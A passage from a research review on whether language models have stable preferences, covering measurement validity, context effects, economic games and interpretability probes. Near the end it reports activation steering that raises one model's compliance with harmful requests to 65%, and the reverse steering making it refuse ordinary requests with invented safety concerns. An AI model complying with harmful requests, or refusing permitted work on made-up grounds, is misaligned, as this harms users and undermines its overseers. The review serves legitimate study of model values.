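Only the third and fourth rows measure differences between models. They add up to 0.224, of which 0.196 changes with the instrument. Hung's main result, that 87.6% of the model-specific variance depends on the instrument, comes from this ratio.

Noisy measurements would produce some apparent dependence on the instrument even if each model had one fixed ranking. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model's answers all came from a single set of preferences. The instrument's share averaged 28% in these simulations and never exceeded 44%. In the real data, it stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or the four outcomes whose verbal scale measured something other than intensity, such as probability or duration.

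The methods that agreed were similar to each other. When results were averaged over the models, the forced choice and the prediction of that choice gave almost the same order of outcomes, with a correlation of 0.99, and the numerical and verbal points games correlated at 0.86. But the forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical game and −0.29 with the verbal one. With only 15 outcomes, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Hung also can't rule out that the negative correlation arose because the verbal scale ran the wrong way, since its favourable half had to be written specially for the study.

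### The generalisability coefficient

To show how far such results can be trusted, Hung used a measure from educational and psychological testing. The generalisability coefficient estimates how much of the variance in a measured profile would reappear with a fresh set of instruments. Here the profile is a model's scores on the 15 outcomes relative to those of other models. With $k$ instruments and $n$ repeats, the coefficient is

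$$G = \frac{V_{\text{shared}}}{V_{\text{shared}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{instrument}}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{\text{repeats}}}{kn}}$$

where $V_{\text{shared}}$ is the 0.0279 that holds across instruments, $V_{\text{instrument}}$ is the 0.1963 that doesn't, and $V_{\text{repeats}}$ is 0.3279. For the study as Hung ran it,

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{5} + \dfrac{0.3279}{25}} = \frac{0.0279}{0.0803} \approx 0.348$$

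A single answer from a single instrument gives

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279} \approx 0.051$$

so only about a twentieth of the variance would carry over to another instrument. Asking the same question again helps very little. Even with unlimited repeats, one instrument can't get above $0.0279/(0.0279+0.1963)$, or 0.124, because repetition doesn't average out the instrument's own contribution.

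Testers often ask for a coefficient of 0.80 before they use a measurement to make a decision about an individual. With five repeats, reaching that would take about 38 instruments. This projection assumes that new instruments would differ from one another as much as these five do on average, so adding 33 more variants of the forced choice wouldn't reach 0.80.

### What the 87.6% leaves out

This figure describes only the differences between models, not the share of a model's preferences that the question creates. If every model had the same stored ranking and every instrument measured it perfectly, the whole ranking would appear in the "Outcome" row, and there would be no differences between models for the coefficient to measure. The five models in the main analysis were similar, with their average profiles correlating at 0.62 to 0.95.

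To judge whether a single model has a ranking, we need to group the rows differently. The part of its ordering that stays the same across instruments is 0.188 + 0.028, or 0.216, and the part that changes is 0.312 + 0.196, or about 0.509. With this grouping, the coefficient for Hung's design rises from 0.348 to about 0.65. This result is less dramatic than the headline, but 70% of a model's ordering still depends on the instrument.

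Among single outcomes, Hung found that models differed most reliably in how willing they were to accept human oversight (a coefficient of 0.89), followed by criticism (0.77) and the properties of a successor model (0.75). The coefficient was zero for deletion of weights, reduced computing power, loss of memory, and the ability to leave a distressing conversation. A zero means that Hung detected no stable difference between the models, so they might all be indifferent to deletion, or all dislike it equally.

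Three of the eight models are missing from the main analysis, which needs a score in every cell. Hermes 3 often ran past the length limit, Llama 3.1 left a few gaps, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18% of the questions. Claude also answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered zero 96% of the time but was kept in the analysis. Standardising would have stretched its few nonzero answers to the same spread as a full set of scores, which probably magnified noise. This can't explain the main result, because the instrument's share stayed high when either Gemini or the exchange-rate question was removed. Standardising also hides whether one model accepts everything more readily than another.

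Hung also did not vary the deployment context, which Trhlik and colleagues found can change exchange rates considerably. Hung planned a behavioural task but never built it. All five instruments therefore use hypothetical questions, and the study does not compare the answers with what a model does when its choice has an effect.

### What economists require of a valuation

Economists have long had to judge answers without knowing the right one. Stated-preference economics, the field behind the clean-air surveys that Slovic discussed, estimates the value of things that nobody buys or sells. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, apply its standards to language models. Before believing a valuation, they would want evidence on several points:

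- *Content validity*: the question describes the choice clearly and asks what it is supposed to ask.
- *Theoretical validity*: answers respond to the things that should matter, in the right direction.
- *Convergent validity*: different methods lead to the same conclusion.
- *Criterion validity*: what respondents say matches what they do when it counts.
- *Reliability*: the answer survives repetition.

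Economists also ask whether respondents have a reason to answer truthfully and believe their answers will matter. It is unclear what either condition would mean for a model with nothing at stake.

Hung's experiment tests convergent validity. Alexander and Kling put theoretical validity first, using a published survey about water quality in American rivers. Six models advised a household on whether to vote for an improvement that would cost it between $20 and $3,000 a year in tax for five years. If the models' answers are theoretically valid, support should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes all 600 times in the first round, even when a household earning $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still recommended voting yes 87% of the time at that price, while support fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

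Models could also fail by ignoring how much they were buying. Cleaning up a whole region should be worth at least as much as cleaning up one river basin inside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region less in five of eight comparisons. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every such test that Alexander and Kling could score.

Changing the format changed Haiku's answers, violating procedure invariance on a scale rarely seen in human experiments. When asked for the highest tax a household earning 100,000 dollars should accept, Haiku typically answered between 575 and 1,650 dollars, depending on the improvement. The limit for a household earning 75,000 dollars should, if anything, have been lower, yet Haiku had advised that household to pay 3,000 dollars every time. Haiku's answers were 2.8 times as high when it was allowed to reason before naming a figure.

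Alexander and Kling didn't put the open-ended question to Sonnet 5 or Terra, so it is unknown whether the newest models would give consistent answers across formats. The two models' valuations were about four and six times the average among people who took the original survey. Passing the theoretical tests doesn't establish a stored value either, because a model could pass by recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it with distance. That rule would be orderly, but its level would be arbitrary, much like the prices people gave after an irrelevant anchor. Because the models were advising someone else, the experiment measures the quality of their advice more directly than any preference of their own.

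### Construction or poor instruments?

Some of the disagreement between methods comes from poor instruments. If Haiku votes "yes" at every price, the vote doesn't measure how it values rivers, and a list of zeros is only weak evidence of what Claude would trade. Comparing such answers with those from a better method can't show that a preference is constructed. Researchers should check that each method passes its own basic tests before asking whether the methods agree.

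Two sound methods of measuring preferences can give different results even when the preferences are stable, as *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* shows for people. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer a likely win to a long shot. They choose the likely win 95% of the time but price it higher only 60% of the time, because pricing is noisier. The other 40 prefer the long shot, but they choose the likely win 45% of the time and price it higher 10% of the time. Each person favours their preferred bet more than half the time under both methods, yet the group as a whole chooses the likely win 75% of the time and prices it higher only 40% of the time. The paper allows for such mixtures in 323 earlier experiments and can rule out stable preferences in only about a fifth of them, even under its strictest assumptions.

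That defence weakens when researchers know which choices and prices came from the same person. Using such data and further assumptions about the noise, the same economists rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of decisions. This kind of test is easy to run on language models, since one model can answer the same question hundreds of times. In Hung's simulations, each model had one set of preferences with added noise, and the simulated disagreement never came close to the observed disagreement.

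Noise alone therefore can't explain why results differ between instruments, which leaves biased instruments and constructed preferences as explanations. An instrument's bias should affect different models in much the same way. In Hung's figures, 0.312 of the 0.509 that changes with the instrument, about 61%, is common to all five models. A researcher could estimate that part from some models and subtract it from the scores of others. The remaining 0.196, nearly as large as the 0.216 that holds steady, is specific to particular models on particular instruments, so no common correction would remove it.

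Models trained on similar text might construct similar answers from the same cues, as people did when they used the prize as a guide when setting prices, so even the common part isn't necessarily bias.

Defenders of a stored ranking can cite *AI Wellbeing* (Ren and colleagues, 2026), which reports that several measures of what models find good or bad for them agree more in larger models. This is the trend to expect if poor comprehension caused most of the disagreement. In one comparison, models read transcripts of conversations as if they had taken part in them. They rated from 1 to 7 how happy each conversation had made them, and separately picked which of two had made them happier. The two measures correlated at an average of 0.47 across 42 models, as Williams (2026) notes in *Do bots feel bad?*.

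But both questions ask about happiness and use the same transcripts. A model could answer both by judging how pleasant a conversation sounds, and Williams argues that such measures don't separate a model's own states from value judgments or role-play. Hung's closely related instruments also agreed with each other, but the forced choice and the points games did not. The disagreement so far refutes the idea that these methods all measure one ranking with only random error. It doesn't show that the preferences are constructed, because nobody has yet compared several methods that each pass the economists' basic tests on the same models and outcomes.

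## 2026: how context and comparison change a model's valuations

Hung changed the method of asking but kept the setting fixed. In June 2026, Trhlik and colleagues instead varied the task while always having models choose between two options. In four deployment contexts, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary). In a fifth, which they call neutral, it only had to compare the options. The prompt opened with a line such as "You are writing a reddit post", followed by the options and an instruction to reason within that task before choosing.

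Trhlik and colleagues had two Llama models, a Qwen model, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 make over 1.2 million choices, about half of them between countries. An earlier audit had found that GPT-4o-mini consistently favoured the Global North, and the researchers wanted to know if such a bias would persist when the context changed. The models compared pairs drawn from 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes". The other two, which country is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy, had answers in published data.

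For each model and question, the study tested whether any two contexts produced different winners. Of the 300 comparisons, 37% showed a statistically significant shift, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Claude shifted most often (33 of 60 comparisons) and the smallest Llama model least often (15 of 60).

They then ran controls on the larger Llama model:

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant shift |
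|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording of the instructions | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The rewording was mild, for example "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one, so a change of context could easily have a larger effect. The percentages count every detectable shift, whatever its size. New wording moved a country by an average of 0.36 places out of 15, while a new context moved it by about one place on the questions of taste.

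Compared with its own average, every model leaned toward the Global South in the vlog and toward the Global North in the neutral context. On questions of taste, the larger Llama ranked northern countries 2.7 places higher than southern ones in the neutral context, but only 0.7 places higher in the vlog.

Context also changed answers to the two factual questions, with significant shifts in 31% of comparisons. Claude's answers on life expectancy differed in 6 of 10. These shifts were small, and Claude presumably has the same information about life expectancy whether it is writing an essay or a vlog. A shift between contexts therefore doesn't prove that the model had no stored answer to report.

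### How the order can hold while the trade-offs move

The other half of the choices covered 50 outcomes from the list in *Utility Engineering*, ranging from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs 20 times in each context, and Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate Thurstonian model to each context's choices. The average correlation between the rankings from two contexts was 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

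The two results are compatible because a rank correlation depends on the squares of the changes in rank, compared with the largest changes possible:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of places outcome $i$ moves, and $n$ is the number of outcomes. With 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 still allows the squared moves to average about 17, as they would if every outcome moved about four places. Nuclear war stays near the bottom in every context, and extreme outcomes like this keep the correlation high even when outcomes with similar ranks trade places.

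Some of those nearby outcomes matter a lot to people who worry about AI. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death in that region when the context was the school essay. It did so for two regions in the vlog context and for none in the other contexts. Qwen's rankings of the 14 outcomes about human life had a correlation of only 0.42 between its two most different contexts.

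Exchange rates can change even when no outcome changes rank. Suppose saving a life has a utility of 4 and receiving a million dollars has a utility of 2, with "no change" at 0. If the money's utility falls to 1 in another context, the order is the same, but the life is now worth four times as much as the money instead of twice as much. Trhlik and colleagues calculated such ratios for every pair of outcomes in all five contexts, then divided each pair's largest ratio by its smallest. The median result was 2.47, ranging from 1.69 for the smallest Llama to 3.68 for Claude.

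The choice of zero affects this figure. Trhlik and colleagues set "no change" to 0 in every context, but a model may value the status quo differently from one context to the next. In the same example, suppose that only "no change" gets worse, by 1. Once the researchers reset it to 0, the life has a utility of 5 and the money 3, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.67, even though the gap between them is still 2. Something like this happened with Mistral, which showed a strong preference against the status quo when writing a Reddit post. A ratio between two gaps, such as the gap between a life and $1 million divided by the gap between $1 million and $100, would not depend on the zero.

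Dividing by utilities close to zero also inflates the extreme results, but it doesn't explain all the variation. When Trhlik and colleagues always divided by the utility of a million dollars, which is well away from zero, rates still varied by a factor of 1.92. Noise is a harder problem, because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if the true rate never changes. The controls for wording and temperature covered only the countries, so there is no baseline for estimating how much of the 2.47 is noise.

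### Why the neutral prompt is also a context

Trhlik and colleagues argue against treating the neutral answers as the model's real preferences and the other four sets as distortions. In the choices between outcomes, the neutral context differed from the others more than any context except Reddit did. The models' written reasoning about countries also differed under the neutral prompt, where they wrote formal, essay-like prose with more hedging words ("perhaps", "might") than in any other context. They typically reached a verdict in the last third of the text, whereas in news articles they did so around the middle.

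A model always computes its answer from some text, and a bare question with two options resembles certain kinds of text, such as a survey or an exam, more than others. The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* did not detect this because they put unrelated material, such as a log of software work, before the question. That material gives the model more to read but no reason to choose differently.

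Trhlik and colleagues concede that they can't tell a change in a model's preferences from a change in the model's estimate of what the user expects. A ghostwriter might praise Nigeria in a travel vlog and Switzerland in a school essay without changing her opinion of either. The researchers reply that their conclusions about context hold whatever the cause. That is true for predicting a model's behaviour, since a safety test in one context may not carry over to another. It doesn't settle whether the model has a stored ranking, because the ghostwriter has one and her recommendations still vary with context. A critic could add that recommending a country in a vlog is a different option from recommending it in an essay.

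### Sharing money, or trading it

In the dictator game, which economists use to test generosity, player A offers player B a share of a pot of money. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a selfish A has no reason to offer anything. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten open models play this game. Most offered close to half, but Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing. The size of the pot made no real difference to any model's offer.

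The description of the game affected Mistral Small 3.2's offers. When the model was advising player A, it recommended offering about 6%. It offered about 51% when the prompt described the game from outside and told it to be player A, and about 29% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player. These last two prompts put the model in the same position, yet its offers differed by 22 percentage points. The advice may not conflict with the offers, because a generous person can still tell a client to keep his money.

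Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount on a position, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at full price. The trader's payoffs are the same as player A's, but offers moved toward zero. This shift isn't necessarily a failure of description invariance, because the two situations differ in ways that people care about. Player A is dividing a windfall, whereas the trader would be giving part of his own property to an institution, so a model with a stable sense of fairness could offer more as player A than as the trader.

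The disguise may also have worked by keeping the models from recognizing a famous experiment. When the models explained their offers, they often cited research on such games. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified an offer of 40% by noting that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. In the dictator game a refusal costs player A nothing, so Phi 4 was probably repeating what it had learned about the ultimatum game.

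Cook and colleagues fitted a utility function that includes a dislike of unequal shares. For an offer $p$ of up to half the pot, it is

$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha(1-2p)$$

where $1-p$ is what player A keeps, and $\alpha$ is how much A dislikes getting the larger share. If $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the best offer is half, and if it is below 0.5, the best offer is nothing. The fitted value for Mistral Small 3.2 was about 2.3, compared with about 0.4 in a review of experiments with people. By this measure the model is much more averse to inequality than people are. But a value of 2.3 implies an offer of half under every description of the game, which is not what the model did.

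Some evidence suggests that the different versions of the game involve some of the same internal mechanisms. Cook and colleagues recorded several models' activations on pairs of currency prompts that described the model as either fair or a rational optimiser. They added the difference between the two sets of activations, called a control vector, to the model's activations while it played the original dictator game. The vector moved offers toward half or toward zero, depending on its sign and strength. The same internal direction can therefore affect choices in both versions, but this doesn't show that the model's ordinary offers depend on it.

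### Rating outcomes alone or together

A model's valuations can also change when the task stays the same and only the available comparisons differ. In October 2026, Marks and Vollberg asked models how it would feel to win or lose sums between 20 pence and 12 pounds, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). They collected ratings in three ways: one outcome per prompt, one at a time with the model's earlier ratings in view, or all 40 outcomes in a single prompt. In the main experiment, nine models rated one outcome per prompt, and two of these, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, also gave ratings in the other two ways.

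Marks and Vollberg summarised the ratings of gains with the curve

$$v(x) = \beta x^{\rho}$$

where $x$ is the amount in pounds, $\beta$ is the rating for winning one pound, and the exponent $\rho$ (unrelated to the rank correlation above) shows how quickly ratings grow with the amount. With an exponent of 1, ten times the money gets ten times the rating. With an exponent near 0, almost any win gets the same rating. These are the fitted ratings for Kimi K2.5:

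| How the model rated outcomes | Exponent | Winning £1 | Winning £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.20 | 18 | 29 |
| With earlier ratings in view | 0.56 | 11 | 40 |
| All together | 0.96 | 5 | 42 |

Kimi rated winning ten pounds as 1.6 times as good as winning one pound when it rated each sum in isolation, and nine times as good when it saw all the outcomes together.

For both models, and for both gains and losses, the exponent was between 0.16 and 0.20 for isolated ratings. It rose to between 0.34 and 0.56 when the model could see earlier ratings, and to between 0.87 and 0.98 when the model rated everything together. The exponent rose in the same way in a second study, in which the models imagined owning shares that had risen or fallen.

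In isolated ratings, eight of the nine models also generally rated gains as more intense than equal losses, while people doing the same task rate them about equally. A Llama model with no post-training showed the same asymmetry, so training on human ratings can't be the only cause. The asymmetry disappeared in GPT-5 nano and reversed in Kimi when they rated all the sums together.

Marks and Vollberg conclude that the models probably construct a valuation when asked for one rather than looking it up in a stored function. They compare the change in the models' valuations to the way people's valuations differ between separate and joint evaluation.

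### Did the valuation change, or only the use of the scale?

There is a less dramatic explanation. A model that sees only "win £1" doesn't know whether the other sums will be pennies or millions, so it has no good way to decide what deserves a 50. Once it can see that the largest sum is £12, it can spread its ratings over the whole scale. In symbols, the rating in condition $c$ could be

$$r_c(x) = h_c(u(x))$$

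where $u$ is a fixed valuation of the money and $h_c$ is the way the model turns a valuation into a number from −50 to 50. If only $h_c$ changes, the model has not constructed a new valuation.

The fitted curves can't rule this out. Kimi's curve rises with the amount in all three conditions, and one rising curve can always be converted into another by stretching and squeezing the scale. In the human study of political candidates, people's preference reversed when they judged the options together because one candidate was better on jobs while the other had a clean record. Marks and Vollberg varied only the amount of money, so a reversal would have required a model to rate a larger win below a smaller one.

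Choices provide some independent evidence, since they don't involve a rating scale. Marks and Vollberg also had the models choose between gambles and certain sums. Kimi and four others took the gamble in at least 94% of cases when it had the higher expected value, and in at most 10% when it had the lower. Suppose that Kimi had instead valued money by its isolated ratings, with an exponent of 0.20. An even chance of £10 would then be worth only

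$$10 \times 0.5^{1/0.20} \approx 0.31$$

pounds, so Kimi should have preferred 32 pence for certain. With the exponent of 0.96 from the joint ratings, the same gamble would be worth £4.86, close to its expected value of £5.

This supports the scale explanation, because a nearly linear valuation of money could produce both the choices and the joint ratings, and the isolated ratings would then be distorted. But Marks and Vollberg point out that every choice shows the model at least two outcomes. Choices should therefore resemble joint ratings on the constructed-preference view too. The models may also have treated the gambles as arithmetic problems and computed the expected value, in which case their choices reveal little about how they value money. When the two options had equal expected values, most models usually took the certain sum.

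Rating everything together also changes the format of the reply to a numbered list, which might itself encourage a model to spread out its numbers. But the exponent also rose when models gave one rating at a time with their earlier answers in view. This condition also made the 30 runs of each model diverge. Some produced nearly straight lines, and others gave almost the same rating to every win. All the runs rated the same sums, so the order of the sums and the first few ratings probably set the pattern for the rest. This resembles the effect of arbitrary anchors in the human experiments, but the runs may have differed only in how they used the scale.

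Researchers could test this directly by keeping each outcome in its own prompt and adding a sentence saying that the sums range from 20 pence to 12 pounds. If that alone straightened the curve, the isolated ratings were curved mostly because the prompts didn't give the range. They could also ask for ratings of options that differ in two respects and check whether their order changes.

Until someone runs such tests, the effects of changing the context are better evidence against a fixed valuation. The models in Trhlik and colleagues' study chose between two outcomes instead of rating them on a scale, so a change in how they used a scale can't explain why the order of many outcomes changed.

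### Better versions of the same outcome

If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this principle to test whether preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, which together with the original formed a ladder of seven steps. A ladder about a recession, for example, could run from the deepest slump to the mildest. After checking the ladders, they kept 100.

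The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed statements about other things and recorded how often the model chose the step. A ladder passed against a given statement if this share never fell from one step to the next. On average across 16 model configurations, 59.5% of these ladder-statement pairs passed. When models chose directly between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, but their choices between a step and a statement about something else didn't always reflect that ranking.

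The model prefers the improved outcome to the original, the original to the alternative, and the alternative to the improved outcome. No utility function can represent such a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. They also found no steady improvement with size, since GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the full GPT-5.4.

The pass rate is hard to interpret on its own because one tiny dip makes a whole ladder fail. The base version of GLM-4.5, for example, passed only 10% of the time, although rising curves fitted its results almost perfectly. For this model, Ajayi and colleagues used exact probabilities instead of counting choices, so even a trivial dip would show up.

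A high pass rate can come from consistent values or from ignoring the differences between steps. If a model picks the alternative every time, the step's share stays at zero and never falls, so the model passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1% with reasoning, but its choices changed little along the ladders. In a separate test, only 58% of its comparisons showed a reliable upward trend, the lowest figure of all. Flat results aren't necessarily a fault, because a model with a firm ranking would also give them if the alternative was far better or far worse than the whole ladder.

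### Does reasoning uncover a preference or build one?

Ajayi and colleagues ran six of the models with reasoning switched off and on. They didn't vary how long the models reasoned.

| Model | Ladders passed, reasoning off | Ladders passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
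| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Five of the six models passed more often with reasoning. But the share of comparisons with a reliable upward trend fell in all six, for example from 82% to 70% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers that are firmer but less sensitive to the differences between steps.

Ajayi and colleagues think that reasoning brings out structure that a model already has. They argue that if reasoning built coherence, it should help most where coherence is lowest. With GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the pass rate from 56% to 90% for ladders about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% for religion. The comparison is fragile, because there were four ladders about life and species and only one about religion. The differences between models also count against this view, since the least coherent model, GPT-5.4 Nano, gained the most.

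Their premise is also doubtful. It should be easier to build a consistent preference when one consideration clearly dominates, as it may when more animals survive, than when reasonable arguments conflict, as they do about religion. We would expect small gains in hard cases on either view.

A better argument for their position is that each choice was made in a separate call, so the model couldn't keep its answers consistent by remembering them. If reasoning made the answers agree, the agreement had to come from the weights and the shared instructions. The weights might contain an evaluation of the outcomes, or a method of argument that usually leads to the same verdict. Similarly, a person can work out the same answer twice by remembering only the principles behind it.

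Trhlik and colleagues repeated their outcome experiment on Qwen without reasoning and found that its valuations varied less across contexts. The median variation in exchange rates was 1.36-fold without reasoning and 2.33-fold with it, and the number of outcomes that changed rank significantly was 28 out of 50 without reasoning and 35 with it. If reasoning uncovered a single ranking, it should have reduced this variation. The results for countries are less clear. The larger Llama showed more statistically significant shifts without reasoning (41 of 60, against 22 with it), partly because its answers were more consistent, which made small shifts easier to detect.

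These models had to reason as part of writing a Reddit post or an essay, which could amplify the context, so the result is a poor test of what calm reflection would do. It does show that written reasoning can move a model further in the direction the prompt suggests. Cook and colleagues give further grounds for caution. Asking for a rationale barely changed most models' offers in the dictator game. In a job-search task, the reasoning versions of Phi 4 were more likely than the ordinary version to accept a permanent wage below their unemployment benefit, even though the prompt told them to maximise lifetime income.

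Reasoning probably does both, depending on what the problem leaves open. It can reveal that "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same result, and in Ge and colleagues' comparison of 20 models, reasoning models were indeed insensitive to whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses. But calculation can't determine how many dollars a life is worth. A model with no settled weight for that trade-off has to get one from somewhere, and the surrounding task is an obvious source.

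Researchers could test whether a model already has a ranking or builds its preference as it reasons by showing it its own conflicting choices from two contexts, removing the writing task and repeatedly asking it to reconsider. If a ranking exists, the model should make the same choice in most runs, regardless of which answer it sees first. If it defends whichever answer it sees first in each run, its reasoning is building the preference.

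## 2025 and 2026: signs of stable values inside models and in their behaviour

Choices that shift with the question or the setting could still come from one internal mechanism for evaluating options. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mechanism in two open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. Their target was an evaluative representation, a pattern of activity that both tracks how a model evaluates an option and affects its choice. A model might represent an ice cream as cold, which only describes it, or as good, which evaluates it.

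### Reading a preference from a model's activity

Gilg and colleagues measured preferences between tasks. Each prompt offered two tasks, such as solving a maths problem and writing a story, and the model chose which to complete. The pool of 6,000 tasks included real requests to chatbots, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The researchers used these choices to fit a utility to each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes.

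They then gave the model each task on its own and recorded its activations at the token that ends the user's message. A linear probe turned these numbers into a predicted utility:

$$\hat{\mu} = w^{\top}x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ gives each of them a weight, and $b$ is a constant. The researchers used 4,000 tasks to find the weights, 1,000 to set the penalty on large weights (which keeps the probe from fitting noise), and the remaining 1,000 to test the result. They call $w$ the preference vector. It defines a direction in the space of activations, and the further a task's activations lie along it, the higher the predicted utility.

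On new tasks, predicted and fitted utilities correlated at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 on topics left out of the probe's training. For comparison, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents the content of a text. This second probe predicted less well, especially on unfamiliar topics, so the models' own activations contain information about their preferences beyond what each task is about.

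The probe also followed preferences when a prompt changed them. Across prompts such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", changes in the probe's scores for tasks on that topic had a correlation of about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. The correlation was 0.88 when the instructions conflicted, as when a model told that it loves cheese and finds maths tedious was given a maths problem about cheese. In another test, researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography. Out of 50 tasks, the one matching that sentence had the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. The tasks stayed the same, so a probe that detected only their content would have missed these changes.

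The direction may represent something broader than a liking for tasks. Without further training, the probe also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. The direction might therefore track whether something is appropriate to say or do in the current conversation, which would often match what the model chooses.

### What happens under an evil persona

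The most striking test used a persona called Damien Kross, whose prompt describes a man who enjoys cruelty. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless version of each, and added a response that did what the request asked. They then compared the probe's scores for the harmful and harmless conversations in Gemma:

| Harmful score minus harmless score | Default assistant | Evil persona |
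|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The researchers trained the probe only on the default assistant's choices, yet under the evil persona, Damien Kross, it scored harmful conversations higher than harmless ones. This suggests that Gemma uses the same direction to represent the assistant's preferences and Kross's. A different persona prompt, for an AI that believes it has experiences, reduced the gap between harmful and harmless conversations without reversing it.

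The reversal is less general than the table suggests. It appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations after the response. The gap shrank but didn't reverse when they read Gemma's activations at the end of the user's message, or Qwen's at either point. The text encoder is also not a purely descriptive baseline, because its scores for true and false statements reversed when the prompt told the model to lie.

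The researchers also measured Gemma's preferences under seven personas, including the default assistant, a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character called Damien Kross. The assistant's utilities correlated at −0.15 with Kross's. But when the researchers applied the assistant's probe to activations from the Kross persona, its predictions correlated at +0.24 with Kross's utilities. In all 42 combinations of one persona's probe with another persona's activations, the predictions matched the second persona's utilities better than the first persona's utilities did.

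This comparison proves less than it seems to. The probe doesn't reproduce the assistant's utilities exactly, and its errors might happen to resemble the evil persona's preferences. A set of predictions that never changed with the persona, and correlated at 0.867 with the assistant's utilities, could still correlate with the evil persona's at up to

$$(0.867)(-0.146) + \sqrt{(1-0.867^2)(1-0.146^2)} \approx 0.37$$

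For personas with similar preferences, a probe could also do better just by smoothing out noise in the utilities, so the cheese and biography tests are better evidence that the readout changes with the model's evaluation.

When the researchers applied one persona's probe to another's activations, the predictions correlated at 0.67 on average with the utilities of the probe's own persona, and at only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. The model evaluates tasks in partly the same way across personas, but each probe also picks up features that matter mostly to its own persona.

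Sharing may also depend on how a persona arises. In a small Llama model, the standard model's probe also worked on 11 characters that developers had trained into the weights. But when Gilg and colleagues trained a sadist into Qwen's weights, the assistant's and the sadist's probes barely worked on each other, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and +0.05 in the other. Each probe still worked on its own persona, at 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist.

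### Changing a choice by changing the activity

To test whether the preference vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues intervened while Gemma was choosing between two tasks. They added the vector to the activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. When the changes were 6% of the activations' usual size, Gemma chose a given task about 1% of the time if they had subtracted the vector over its words and about 99% of the time if they had added it. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

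The same vector worked under six other personas, where the average share went from about 5% to 95%. It could also make Damien Kross choose the helpful task. If the vector had only made the model more obedient to its persona, it should have pushed him toward the harmful task whichever task the researchers boosted.

Adding the vector throughout a conversation also raised Gemma's compliance with a set of harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it made Gemma refuse ordinary requests and justify the refusals with invented safety concerns. In one example, Gemma's stated willingness to do a task rose from 0 out of 10 to 12 out of 10.

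These results show that the vector can influence Gemma's answers, not just summarize them. They don't show how much it contributes to ordinary choices, because strong enough steering can override whatever normally determines those choices. The researchers also chose which range of steering strengths to report after seeing some of the results, and they found other, unrelated directions that predict preferences too. Steering Qwen along its own preference vector had no comparable effect.

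### Is this a stored ranking?

If a model had only many separate responses to cues, it would be surprising to find one direction that predicts its choices on unfamiliar topics and also controls them. Gemma's default preferences were also quite stable. Utilities measured with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." correlated at 0.975 with those measured without it.

But a model can use the same preference vector in two conversations without ranking tasks the same way in both. The vector may carry the result of an evaluation to the parts of the network that make the choice, while the prompt determines which evaluation the model computes. This would explain why the same vector can favour harmless tasks in one conversation and harmful ones in another.

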